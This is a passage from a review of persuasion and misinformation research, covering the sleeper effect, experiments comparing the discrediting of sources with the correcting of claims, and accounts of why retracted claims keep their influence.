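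The elaboration likelihood model is hard to test because the same feature of a message can work through either route. *Need for Cognition Among Users of Self-Monitoring Systems for Physical Activity* describes this as the model's "multiple roles" principle. For example, a careful reader might treat a surgeon's training as a good reason to believe a claim about surgery. A source effect therefore doesn't prove that people were thinking lazily, so researchers have to look at when the effect appears and how long it lasts.

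Kumkale and colleagues did this by dividing the studies by whether readers probably already had an opinion on the topic, such as gun control, or could not have had one, such as when the topic was an invented brand. The figures below show the trusted source's advantage immediately after the message and at the later test.

| Readers | Little or moderate knowledge of the topic | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
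| No existing opinion | 0.75, then 0.35 | 0.46, then 0.29 |
| Existing opinion | 0.33, then 0.19 | 0.24, then 0.16 |

Knowledge reduced the effect of the source, as both theories predict, but only among people who had no opinion yet. Among those who had one, the difference in the source's effect (0.33 versus 0.24) could easily be chance, and it made no difference whether the topic affected them personally. A source seems to have less influence on people who already have an opinion, however much or little they think about the message.

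The effect of the source also faded fastest among people with no opinion and little knowledge, falling by more than half. Messages with no information about the source lost only 0.07 standard deviations of their persuasive effect over time. This fits the idea that these readers used the source as a shortcut. It also means that distrust protects people best on unfamiliar subjects, but much of that protection soon fades. The reviewers inferred what readers knew from the studies' topics and descriptions, so the groupings are approximate.

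### The army film and the failed replications

During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers a series of propaganda films called *Why We Fight*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them one of the films, *The Battle of Britain*, and compared them with the opinions of soldiers who had not seen it. The film had a larger effect after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this a sleeper effect in their 1949 book. They suggested several explanations, including that the soldiers had forgotten the source sooner than the content. They thought this was most likely when the content was well presented but people suspected the source.

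Researchers now distinguish two kinds of sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who discounted a message become more persuaded by it over time, and this rise is larger than any among people who never received the message. If the message first pushed people in the opposite direction, a return to their original view doesn't count. In a relative sleeper effect, the discounted message loses less of its influence over time than the same message from a trusted source. For example, if agreement falls from 7 to 5 among readers of the trusted source and stays at 4 among readers of the distrusted one, the gap shrinks from three points to one, although nobody has become more persuaded.

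Researchers easily found relative effects but had trouble finding absolute ones. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 people and found only relative effects. Capon and Hulbert had already concluded in a 1973 review that the effect was so unreliable that researchers should stop looking for it.

Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these studies could not have produced an absolute effect. For that effect to occur, the message has to be persuasive without the cue, and the cue has to cancel that persuasion completely at first. People then have to stop connecting the cue with the message while the message still has some persuasive force. When they met these conditions with an article against the four-day working week, Gruder and colleagues found an absolute effect, but they did not find one with a message about turning at a red traffic light.

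### Seventeen experiments

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) looked for a procedure that would reliably produce the effect. In the first 16 of its 17 experiments, 478 people read a series of short messages on a computer and gave their opinions after seeing varying numbers of other screens. Some messages praised invented products and came either from the manufacturer or from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. Others argued for a policy, such as giving schoolchildren free textbooks.

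The first four experiments named the source before the message and found no absolute sleeper effect. In the seventh, some people read a message about a product and learned two screens later that it came from the manufacturer. Their opinion of the product rose with time. The twelfth experiment repeated this almost exactly and found no such rise. Across the 16 experiments, only five of 26 tests produced a statistically reliable effect, but in four of those five, the discounting information came after the message. Even in that order, the average effect was very small.

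In the seventeenth experiment, Pratkanis and colleagues reused Gruder's article on the four-day week. Students read each paragraph twice and underlined the main points. In a note placed either before or after the article, the magazine's editor said that new research had shown its conclusion to be false. Near the note, the article included pushy phrases, such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", to provoke resistance. The students rated the writer's trustworthiness and gave their opinions, and six weeks later an interviewer telephoned them for what appeared to be an unrelated survey.

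Students who read the note last were not persuaded at first, but after six weeks they had moved reliably towards the article's position. This increase was less certain with a shorter version of the article. Students who read the note first were moderately persuaded from the start, and the effect faded slightly. By the time of the telephone call, only 8.4% of those who had read the article could say what the note contained.

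This is probably the best-known demonstration of an absolute sleeper effect, but the editor's note was a correction and did not directly discredit the writer, whose trustworthiness ratings fell anyway. The procedure was also unusual, since few people underline the main points of an article, learn immediately afterwards that it is wrong and then rate its author.

### Three explanations

The original explanation was that people forget the source. Hovland and Weiss dropped it after finding that their own readers remembered the authors, and proposed dissociation instead. In this account, people still remember the source but link it less strongly to the message, so they "remember what was said without thinking about who said it", in the words of the Yale group's 1953 book.

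Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some people who the speaker was just before a second test, three weeks after the first. Kumkale and colleagues calculated that the trusted speaker's initial advantage was 0.35 standard deviations in both groups. By the second test, it had fallen to 0.02 in the group without a reminder and risen to 0.75 in the group with one, so people could still use what they knew about the speaker when reminded of it. The reminder may also have worked partly as a fresh warning, which would explain why the advantage ended up larger than it began.

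Pratkanis and colleagues preferred a third explanation, which they called differential decay. They treated the message and the cue as two opposing messages whose effects fade at different speeds. If an article moves opinion up by ten points and a note about it moves opinion down by ten, nothing changes at first. But if the article's effect halves every six weeks and the note's halves every week, opinion will be up about 5.4 points after two weeks and 4.8 points after six. The gain will then slowly fade.

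This explanation's main advantage is that it accounts for why the order of message and cue matters. In older experiments with two opposing messages, the second initially had more influence, but the effect of the first lasted longer. A cue that comes after the message should therefore have a strong but short-lived effect. If the cue comes first, people may argue with the message as they read and so store the two together. Dissociation predicts no difference between the two orders unless one also assumes that a late cue is only loosely attached to the message.

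Memory tests have not settled which of the three explanations is right. In the 11 datasets where Kumkale and Albarracín could check, the sleeper effect was weaker when more people remembered the cue. But people who don't mention a source may have forgotten it entirely or may just not have thought of it, and most experiments used tests that can't distinguish the two. This uncertainty may not matter much to anyone issuing a warning, because all three explanations suggest that repeating the warning later would help.

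### What the pooled evidence shows

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, persuasion rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations among people who received a discounting cue, and fell by 0.21 among those who were given a reason to trust the message, such as a credible source. But opinions also rose by 0.08 among people who received no message, although that figure was less certain. The overall result was therefore a relative sleeper effect.

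The average hides a large difference between cues that came before the message and cues that came after it.

| Study conditions | Change when the cue came first | Change when the cue came last |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Little or moderate knowledge of the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

An absolute effect of about 0.25 appeared when the cue came last and people had good reason or opportunity to think about the message. The elaboration likelihood model had predicted this. People who think about the arguments remember them, and a cue that arrives afterwards can suppress the arguments' effect only after people have taken them in. Persuasion also rose more when the cue had initially cancelled more of the message's effect. That may be partly a statistical necessity, since opinions that start lower have more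 room to rise.

The review's own list of studies gives reason for caution. Across the ten data sets in which the cue came last and the topic mattered to readers, the combined rise was 0.26. Seven came from Gruder and colleagues, and two from a repeat of their experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues. Eight used the same article about the four-day week. Only one used a distrusted source as the cue, while the others used notes saying that the message was false, pushy wording, or both.

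The type of cue seems to matter a lot. Persuasion rose by 0.22 when the cue was a note saying the message was wrong, but by only 0.02 when it was a distrusted source. Timing explains part of this difference, because the notes always came last. But even when experimenters named the distrusted source last, persuasion rose by only 0.09, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.21.

There is thus little evidence that people who discount a claim because of its author usually come to believe it more over time. The effect of the source shrinks, but mostly because trusted sources lose their advantage. Evidence for an actual rise in belief is stronger when a correction follows the persuasive message, but that evidence depends heavily on one article.

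The length of the delay made no clear difference, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on fading memories. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that longer delays weaken memory for the arguments as much as memory for the source. The studies were small, with a median of 27 people in the groups that received a discounting cue, and nearly nine in ten studies used university students.

### Weak arguments from trusted sources

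*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* reports three experiments on whether people might remember a credible source but forget its weak arguments, the reverse of remembering good arguments but forgetting a bad source. Weak arguments from a credible source became more persuasive over time if people had paid attention to the communicator. The proposed explanation is that people later rebuild their opinion mainly from memory, and they remember that somebody credible was in favour.

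Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that this happens only if the source remains credible (*‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*). Discrediting a trusted source after it makes a poor argument might therefore stop the argument from becoming more persuasive, even if hardly anyone found it convincing at first.

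### Tests with advertising and online misinformation

Recent experiments have looked for similar changes with more familiar material. In *Source memory for advertisements* (2020), people rated the credibility of product claims labeled as coming from either an advertisement or a trustworthy product test. The label had a large effect on the first ratings and a much smaller one on later ratings. Average credibility fell over that time, so this may have been a relative effect, in which claims from the trusted source accounted for most of the drop.

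*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) examined "disputed" tags on fake news articles. The tags helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time. People may see a tagged article again without its tag, for instance when a friend sends it to them, so a tag that works only while it is visible gives limited protection. The return of bias is not necessarily a sleeper effect in the strict sense, since people may have gone back to judging the stories by their politics while still remembering which ones were tagged.

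Five studies of sensational headlines, which PsyPost described in *shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, found a clearer rebound. Sensational wording at first lowered belief in related arguments, but belief later rose, and both effects were of medium size. The cue was the headline's style, which could make the news look fake or low in quality even to readers who knew nothing about the publisher.

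Some researchers now design experiments on the assumption that the sleeper effect will occur. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, for example, participants waited 45 minutes before the final test because the researchers expected information about a source, when given after the message, to have lost its influence by then. That is a strong assumption, given how uncertain the pooled evidence is for distrusted sources identified after the message.

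## Experiments that discredit a source after it has made a claim

People often learn why they should distrust a source only after they have read its claim. For example, a journalist uncovers a payment to the source, or somebody points out that a bestselling health writer never studied medicine. Until recently, researchers had seldom tested whether discrediting the source at that stage can reduce belief by itself. Several teams had paired an attack on the source with a statement that the claim was false, which made it impossible to tell how much each contributed.

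### How much discreditation does by itself

Ecker and colleagues tested attacks on the source separately from corrections of the claim. Their 292 participants, all in the United States, each read five invented news stories. One was the story of Dr Rivett and Cendexyl. In the others, a source claimed that a new mine would protect Indigenous rock art, that burglaries were rising in a renewed beachside suburb, that a band had cancelled a concert because it had split up, or that a restaurant had closed because of vermin. Each person read one story without its claim, one with the claim left unchallenged, and three in which a further statement attacked the source, corrected the claim or did both. Every attack revealed that the source had a vested interest. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated the statements used to calculate misinformation reliance.

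| What readers saw | Average reliance (0 to 10) | Share of the claim's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 4.11 | – |
| Claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 0% |
| Claim, then discreditation | 5.17 | 62% |
| Claim, then correction | 4.62 | 82% |
| Claim, then both | 4.17 | 98% |

*The last column divides each fall in reliance by 2.76, the difference between the first two rows.*

Discreditation alone removed about three-fifths of the claim's effect. The remaining 38% is not necessarily an error in reasoning, because undisclosed funding hardly proves that a researcher's word is worthless. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with the starting values used earlier for Rivett, belief would fall by the same share if trust in her dropped from 0.8 to about 0.38. The comparison is loose because the experiment's ratings are not probabilities.

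Among readers who saw both the correction and the discreditation, reliance on the claim was indistinguishable from that of readers who never saw it, which is rare in this kind of experiment. But the claims were fairly plausible to begin with, so reliance did not have far to fall. Discrediting the source reduced reliance by 1.70 points on its own, but by only 0.45 points when added to a correction. Some overlap was almost inevitable, because the separate effects of the two statements add up to more than the whole effect of the claim. Ecker and colleagues suggest that discreditation may make a correction more memorable or less uncomfortable to accept. It may also persuade people who care more about honesty than about the details of the evidence.

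Part of the 62% may also come from people simply following the advice to disregard the claim, which no group received without a reason.

Experiments by Cone, Flaharty and Ferguson provide some evidence that people do more than comply. *Source credibility is key to derailing fake news* (2019), Cornell University's announcement of the work, describes seven experiments with more than 3,100 people. In one, participants formed a good impression of a man named Kevin and were then told that he had been arrested for abusing his wife. When the news came from police reports, their automatic reactions to Kevin immediately became more negative. When it came from a friend of his ex-girlfriend, their reactions stayed positive. In a separate experiment, the source made the same difference even when people first believed the information and only later learned that its source was questionable.

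People find it harder to adjust a gut reaction to please an experimenter than to adjust a rating. But an impression of a person differs from a belief about a drug. The friend was also a weak source from the start, whereas Rivett had seemed a good one.

### Discreditation compared with correction

Ecker and colleagues found that a correction worked somewhat better than discrediting the source, by 0.55 points, but they wanted to see this repeated with other materials before drawing strong conclusions. Two other teams found no advantage for corrections. Each team challenged the claim in a different way, so their results disagree less than they appear to.

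Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 students and then 199 American adults a series of claims by scientists on unfamiliar or invented subjects. In one, a Dr Martinez had found that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, while others were followed by a single sentence attacking the research or the researcher. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist.

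| Sentence added after the claim (foot-powder version) | Shift against the claim, students | Shift against the claim, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Martinez made up data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Martinez made up data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid Martinez as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Martinez's degree is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
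| Many researchers in the field consider Martinez sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

*Averages over all 12 claims used in the test.*

Barnes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the effects of the first four sentences, so a conflict of interest damaged a claim as much as a flaw in the study behind it. The last two sentences had no reliable effect.

A missing control group makes the study poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the foot powder fails to prevent cancer. The gynaecologist in the Cendexyl story said that, on the overall evidence, the claim was false. If readers trust her, her statement should lower their belief more than news of a weak study or a payment would. Both sets of results can therefore be right.

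The same reasoning might explain why saying that a scientist had fabricated data in the study behind a claim reduced belief no more than saying the scientist had fabricated data in an earlier study. Barnes and colleagues had expected the first accusation to have the largest effect because it discredited both the scientist and the data. They suggest that one attack may leave little trust for another to remove. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, losing all trust in a source only returns belief to its level before the source made the claim, so four different attacks could reduce belief to the same level. Barnes and colleagues had no group that judged the claims without a scientist behind them, so it isn't possible to check whether belief had fallen that far.

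*Discrediting Health Disinformation Sources* (Swire-Thompson, Kilgallen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,568 people. In the first two, representative US samples read about Dr Sarah Smith, the author of a bestselling book on surviving cancer. Some participants then learned that she had no relevant expertise, while others read corrections of her claims. Learning of her lack of expertise reduced belief in her claims at least as much as the corrections did.

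However, the corrections explained that Smith was wrong about fluoride, stress, artificial sweeteners and inherited cancer. Participants then rated different claims, including that sugar makes cancer spread faster and that aluminium in antiperspirants causes breast cancer. Those who read the corrections learned that Smith was often wrong, which is a reason to distrust her, but learned nothing directly about the claims they rated. Swire-Thompson and colleagues were in effect comparing two ways of discrediting her.

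Ecker and colleagues' experiment therefore remains the most direct comparison between discrediting a source and correcting its claim, and it favours correction when somebody credible can provide it. Discrediting the source has practical advantages that the experiment did not test. One well-documented attack may weaken many claims from a persistent source, and a critic can report a conflict of interest before anyone knows whether the claim is true. The second advantage is also a danger, because such reports can discredit true claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of anti-vaccine websites alleged that conflicts of interest were widespread in biomedicine, and their own results suggest that such allegations are persuasive.

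### Which accusations work

Barnes and colleagues' results seem to show that people care about a scientist's honesty and barely at all about competence, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their third experiment, participants, about half of them vaccinated against COVID-19, read about George Davis, supposedly a medical researcher with a Harvard doctorate who had written a bestseller on vaccine studies. Some learned that Davis's doctorate was in media communications and journalism, and that he had never taken a course in immunology or virology or published a scientific paper. Others learned that an anti-mandate lobbying group had paid him large sums, and that he owned 85% of a company selling treatments for "vaccine injuries", a stake that might earn him up to $2 million a year.

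That conflict of interest is far more serious than eight years of consulting for a foot-powder company. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had predicted that disclosing it would work best, but immediately after reading, people told about Davis's lack of expertise believed his claims about COVID-19 less than people told about the conflict. The researchers concluded that highlighting low expertise was the most effective approach for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, although it had no clear advantage over correcting Davis's other claims when they combined the two groups.

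The accusations against Davis were stronger than those Barnes and colleagues used, which probably explains much of the difference in results. A scientist who is sloppy or has a degree from a poor university may still know more than the reader, but Davis turned out to have no medical training. The attack on him also included three paragraphs of checkable details, such as the subjects of his degrees. A reader could reasonably act on those details but ignore the single sentence of hearsay that "many researchers feel that he is sloppy."

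The attacks on Smith and Davis were also partly attacks on their honesty, because both had let people think they were medical experts. Smith's undergraduate degree was from Harvard, but in English literature, and her doctorate from Berkeley was in anthropology. A reader who learns this may well feel misled. In exploratory analyses of the first two experiments, pointing out Smith's low expertise lowered ratings of her trustworthiness as well as her expertise. A cleaner test of competence would use a source who had never hidden a lack of qualifications.

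Readers who can judge research for themselves may weigh accusations differently. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Wolters and colleagues, in which scientists rated credibility and the quality of a researcher's methods affected their ratings much more than the source of funding did.

A poor record is another common reason for distrust, and is often easier to document than a motive. Ecker and colleagues compared a poor record with a conflict of interest in a second experiment, which used four stories and had 564 participants. Half the participants read claims from a person, such as Dr Rivett, and the other half read claims from an invented media outlet, such as *Frontier Magazine*. Some then learned that the source had a conflict of interest, such as taking money from a pharmaceutical trade group, and others that it had a history of "false, unfounded, and misleading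 claims". After measuring how much participants relied on the claims, the researchers asked them how credible the source was and how far they would believe new claims from it.

| Source and reason for distrust | Reliance on the claim | Share of effect removed | Credibility of the source | Belief in its new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, unchallenged | 6.63 | 0% | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Person, conflict of interest | 5.09 | 56% | 4.26 | 4.60 |
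| Person, poor record | 4.71 | 70% | 3.59 | 4.10 |
| Outlet, unchallenged | 6.71 | 0% | 6.48 | 5.89 |
| Outlet, conflict of interest | 5.18 | 63% | 4.64 | 4.70 |
| Outlet, poor record | 5.30 | 58% | 4.48 | 4.63 |

*Readers who saw no claim averaged 3.90 for reliance in the group with personal sources and 4.28 in the group with outlets.*

Ecker and colleagues had expected attacks alleging a conflict of interest to work better than attacks on a source's record, because a conflict of interest gives a specific reason to doubt what the source says on that subject. Instead, attacks on the record worked slightly better when the source was a person, and there was no reliable difference when it was an outlet. This suggests that an attack doesn't need to explain why the source would mislead anyone. It doesn't show which kind of attack generally works better, though, because "false, unfounded, and misleading"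 is a harsh description of a record, and a milder one might have had less effect.

A poor record also hurt outlets a little less than people. Ecker and colleagues think readers hold outlets to a lower standard because they publish a lot under time pressure, much of it by different authors and about events that are still unfolding. The difference may also be sensible, since past errors are better evidence about the next statement from the person who made them than about the next article from a magazine with dozens of writers. But the difference was only about half a point of reliance, and both accusations worked against both kinds of source, so the kind of source can't explain why discreditation has failed completely in some other experiments.

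### Experiments in which discreditation made no difference

In *Promoting COVID-19 vaccine confidence through public responses to misinformation*, Wood, Juanchich and colleagues (2023) tested discreditation on a real and contentious subject. They surveyed people in the United States and the United Kingdom about the risks of COVID-19 vaccines in January 2022, and asked again in February after showing them a news story. In some versions of the story, health professionals or politicians corrected false claims about the vaccines, and in others they criticised the people spreading them.

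Criticism had no effect on beliefs about vaccine risks in either country, whoever it came from. Corrections by politicians also had no effect, but corrections by health professionals reduced those beliefs in the UK. In the US, the effect of corrections by health professionals was weaker and not statistically reliable, and it was larger among liberals and moderates than among conservatives.

An earlier report on the same experiment, *Mobilised Misinformation* (Wood, Juanchich and colleagues, 2022), helps to explain the failure. Some participants read about an invented protest at which anti-vaccine activists claimed that the vaccines caused infertility and miscarriages. They were no more likely to believe such claims than people who had read about a climate protest, so discrediting the protesters had no measurable effect to reverse. Doctors' corrections could still work because they addressed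 worries that readers already had.

The accusations also differed in kind. Wood and colleagues describe the messages as condemnation and criticism of the protesters. A reader can learn from condemnation that doctors disapprove of a group without learning anything new about the group's knowledge or motives. Ecker and colleagues similarly conclude that statements that merely disparage are likely to be ineffective. Wood and colleagues had thought the condemnation might backfire, but it didn't.

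Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) also report a null result in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, which presented the warehouse fire story to 365 people as a series of breaking-news posts. One group read no correction. The others read that there had been no paint or gas. For one of these groups, the correction added that the original report was a lie, and for another, that it was an honest mistake.

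People who saw no correction blamed the paint and gas for the fire about three times as often as those who saw one. Adding that someone had lied made no detectable difference, and neither did adding that someone had made a mistake. A second experiment, with 158 people, had the same result for the fire story and for a new one about a van crash wrongly blamed on a drunk driver.

Both explanations always accompanied a correction, so the experiments did not test the effect of an accusation of lying alone. They also do not rule out a modest benefit. In the larger experiment, people who read about the lie blamed the paint and gas 1.05 times as often as people who read only the correction, but the plausible range ran from about a third less often to nearly 50% more often. That range excludes a benefit as large as the one Ecker and colleagues found, where discrediting the source removed almost all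 of the claim's influence that remained after the correction. The second experiment had only about 20 people in each group and could not have detected a small difference.

On theoretical grounds, the added explanation should have little effect, because someone who accepts that the closet was empty learns nothing more about the fire from hearing why somebody said otherwise. Discrediting the source can help only readers who still doubt the correction, and Connor Desai and Reimers point out that an accusation of lying might make those readers more suspicious of everyone in the story, including whoever issued the correction. In the Cendexyl story, by contrast, the gynaecologist gave readers a reason to believe her over Rivett, because Rivett had a hidden financial interest and she apparently did not.

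People can also think worse of a source without changing their minds about what it told them. Connor Desai and Reimers describe an experiment by Green and Donahue, who told readers that the author of a report had either invented it or got things mixed up. Readers thought less of the author who had invented it, but the report continued to influence their beliefs equally in both cases.

### Trust in the source and belief in its other claims

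In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, discrediting a source lowered both its credibility, by 1.8 to 3.0 points, and belief in its new claims, by 1.2 to 1.8 points. Some of those claims were about different matters. For instance, readers of the Cendexyl story rated a claim that a drug called Tofasidone could relieve the symptoms of polycystic ovary syndrome. Distrust that begins with one claim can apparently spread to others in the same field, as Collins and colleagues' experiment on cough remedies and heart medicine also suggested.

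This was an easy test, because the questions named the source each time and readers had learned about it only minutes earlier. Online, they would have to notice the source's name and remember what was wrong with it. Lower belief in new claims also doesn't necessarily mean that readers got better at telling true claims from false ones. They had no way to tell whether Tofasidone worked, and they would presumably have been just as sceptical of a true claim from the same source. Ecker and colleagues warn that people who spread disinformation can use the same technique to discredit trustworthy sources.

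A correction also lowers trust in the source of the misinformation, even when it contains no personal attack. Westbrook, Wegener and Susmann (2023), in *Mechanisms in continued influence*, found this in three studies, the last of them preregistered. People who thought worse of the source after the correction tended to believe the misinformation less. This correlation doesn't show which caused which, since people who already doubt a claim may think less of whoever made it. In the second study, Westbrook and colleagues also attacked the source directly, and this reduced the remaining belief further. Their results suggest that corrections work partly by making people doubt the source.

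If so, a correction should work less well on people who are unwilling to doubt the source. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' vaccine experiment, for example, correcting Davis's other claims reduced his credibility among vaccinated participants but not among unvaccinated ones. Most of the corrections cited American health agencies. An unvaccinated reader who distrusted those agencies, or already agreed with Davis, would have had little reason to think less of him for contradicting them.

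Information about his training and his income did reduce his credibility among unvaccinated people. Such facts may be easier to accept because they don't require readers to change their minds about vaccines. This is encouraging for anyone trying to reach people who reject official corrections, but the evidence comes from exploratory comparisons in one experiment with an invented source. Followers of a real public figure might dismiss the accusations or already know about them.

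Attacks on Davis also changed opinions of him much more than opinions of his claims. The differences between groups in how ratings changed had a partial eta squared of 0.22 for his credibility and 0.06 for belief in his claims. The claims were real ones that participants had probably met before, such as that the vaccines were developed too quickly to be safe. Someone who already believed this for other reasons would have little reason to change their mind after losing trust in Davis. By contrast, Ecker and colleagues had invented Cendexyl, so readers had only Rivett's word for the claims about it. The 62% in their first experiment is therefore a poor guide to how discrediting a source would affect a familiar belief.

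It isn't clear whether being wrong damages every source's credibility equally. *The differential consequences of correcting misinformation for high and low credibility sources* (Dobbs, Butler and Swire-Thompson, 2026) reports two experiments that compared corrections of doctors with corrections of politicians. The simplest version of Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts no difference once everyone agrees that a claim was false, because it assumes that a reliable source never makes false claims. In practice, people probably allow trusted sources some honest mistakes and expect politicians to get things wrong.

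### One week later

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes, so they can't show whether the effect of discrediting a source lasts. Ecker and colleagues suspect it may fade, because it depends on people remembering who made the claim. Swire-Thompson and colleagues checked this by asking participants in the vaccine experiment to rate Davis and his claims again after one week.

Belief mostly returned to where it would have been without any intervention. It stayed lower only among vaccinated people who had learned about Davis's lack of expertise. His credibility recovered less than belief did. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people who had read about his lack of expertise or his conflicts of interest still trusted him less, although the differences were smaller than at first.

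This pattern resembles the dissociation of source and message that Hovland and Weiss proposed. Participants seem to have kept a lower opinion of Davis while returning to their earlier views on vaccines. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation, because the attacks initially changed belief much less than credibility, and a smaller effect becomes undetectable sooner. Either way, measuring people's opinion of a source is a poor substitute for measuring their belief in its claim, particularly after a delay.

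## Memory and mock-jury experiments: when the reader learns about the source

In the vaccine experiment, people still distrusted George Davis after most of the effect of that distrust on their beliefs had faded. To explain results like this, researchers need to know what people store in memory when they read a claim and what they recall when later asked about it. Psychologists developed two main accounts of this to explain the continued influence effect. The accounts differ on whether revealing a bad source can still help after someone has absorbed its claim.

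### Two accounts of continued influence

According to the model-updating account, readers build a picture of an event as they read, which psychologists call a situation model. It includes the reader's own inferences and feelings as well as the stated facts. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the explosions and the smoke, so a reader who removes them can make little sense of the fire. Some readers therefore leave part of the claim in place. The error happens while they process the retraction, and their later answers reflect the faulty picture.

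According to the retrieval-failure account, readers store both the claim and the retraction, and the error happens when they answer a question. A question about the fire brings the paint to mind automatically, but remembering the retraction takes effort that people don't always make.

The first account explains why students in the warehouse experiment mostly stopped reasoning from the paint and gas when they had signs of arson as an alternative explanation. The second account fits findings that a claim has more influence when it is more familiar and when people remember its retraction less well. However, most students who read the warehouse retraction remembered it and still relied on the claim. This is a problem for the second account but doesn't rule it out, because people can remember a retraction when asked and still not think of it unprompted.

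If retracted claims persist because they explain other things, claims that explain little should be easier to drop. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on isolated claims about a person. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them mundane, such as that he liked to sing in the car. One was damaging, for instance that he had slept with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read a retraction of it. The evidence for continued influence was mixed, even though the researchers added a visit to a marriage therapist to tie the claim to the rest of the story.

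Eye movements show more directly what happens during reading. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article said somebody had started a fire deliberately, and the second sometimes said lightning had caused it. Readers put more effort into passages that contradicted what they had read earlier, so they did notice the corrections. Better readers also benefited more from the corrections.

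Some of the corrections in that study repeated the original claim before rejecting it. People read these corrections faster, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the reminder helped them connect the new information with the old. The evidence on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and combine information, is less clear. Some studies have found that people with greater working memory capacity are less affected by retracted claims, as the model-updating account would suggest, but others have found no relationship.

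### Journalists, bloggers and dead fish

Carolin Hey, Marie Luisa Schaper and Ute Bayen tested the two accounts by varying when readers learned about a source. If people use what they know about a source when they answer questions, learning it after the claim should have about the same effect as learning it before. If they use it only while building their picture of the event, learning it afterwards should have no effect.

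In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, 435 young adults in the UK read a news report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river because of dead fish. In the third paragraph, one man said a pharmaceutical company had deliberately dumped toxic waste. In the sixth, another man said there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory complied with all standards. Each man was either a journalist or a blogger. A 30-word description of each man included an example of him sharing something true or, for the bloggers, something wrong or misleading.

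Half of the participants read each description just before the man's statement. The other half saw only his name at that point and read the description after answering nine questions about the event, on topics such as the health risk of drinking the water. Everyone answered these questions after the accusation and again after the retraction, which let the researchers measure how much the accusation influenced each reader's understanding of the event. Participants then spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning problems and *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they rated their agreement with six statements that fitted the accusation, such as that the company should take responsibility.

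| Change in final agreement with the accusation | Described before the statement | Described after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Informant is a journalist, not a blogger | +0.70 | +0.06 |
| Retractor is a journalist, not a blogger | −0.64 | −0.10 |

*In standard deviations, calculated from the paper's regression weights.*

Early descriptions had a substantial effect, and the informant's credibility mattered about as much as the retractor's. There was no detectable effect when the descriptions came late, though there may be a small one, plausibly up to about a third of a standard deviation, which is still smaller than the early effects.

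This result counts against the idea that continued influence comes only from retrieval failures, because all the participants had read both descriptions long before the final test. But Hey and colleagues displayed the descriptions again when they asked participants to rate the sources, so the ratings don't show whether anyone still remembered the descriptions unaided. People who learned about the sources late may have forgotten the descriptions sooner, or forgotten which man had said what.

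The model-updating account also fits the informant better than the retractor. The informant's credibility affected final answers almost entirely through the reader's picture of the event, but only about a quarter of the retractor's effect came through that picture. Hey and colleagues suggest that some readers separately remembered how credible the retractor was and used this at the final test, which would mean that retrieval plays some role. In the early groups, readers' picture of the event before the retraction also predicted their final answers about as well as their picture afterwards. These readers seem to have kept the old picture alongside the revised one.

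Knowing the sources early shifted belief from the bloggers to the journalists, but it did not make people less likely to accept the accusation overall. Readers who knew only the informant's name believed him about as much as readers who knew he was a journalist with a good record. Persuasion experiments with unnamed sources had found something similar. Anyone who reveals a bad source late therefore has to undo trust that readers have already given.

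### Why a late attack on a source can still work

Yet people sometimes withdraw that trust, as they did when Ecker and colleagues discredited Dr Rivett after her claim. *Dynamic source credibility and its impacts on knowledge revision* (2024) also found that readers changed their opinion of a source after reading its text. In that study, a refutation could help correct readers' knowledge even when they learned only later that its source was credible.

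One possible explanation is that Rivett had a motive to mislead, whereas the bloggers just had a bad example on their record. It is the only explanation that anyone has tested. Ecker and colleagues' second experiment showed that a late attack on a source can succeed without mentioning a motive.

The advice to disregard Rivett's claims may also have helped. The descriptions of the bloggers contained no such advice, so readers had to work out for themselves what a blogger's past mistake implied about dead fish. Ecker and colleagues did not test the advice on its own.

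The same 30 words about the bloggers changed belief when they came first, so the description was not too weak to have an effect. A description that comes later might have to be more severe to have the same effect. Testing this would require giving mild and severe descriptions at both points in the story, which neither team did.

The delay before the final test probably explains only part of the difference. Ecker and colleagues waited one minute and Hey and colleagues waited 45 minutes, and the sleeper effect experiments suggest that a cue placed after a message has a strong effect that soon fades. However, even the late groups learned about the informant before they read the retraction. His credibility already made no difference when they answered the nine questions directly after the retraction, before the long delay began.

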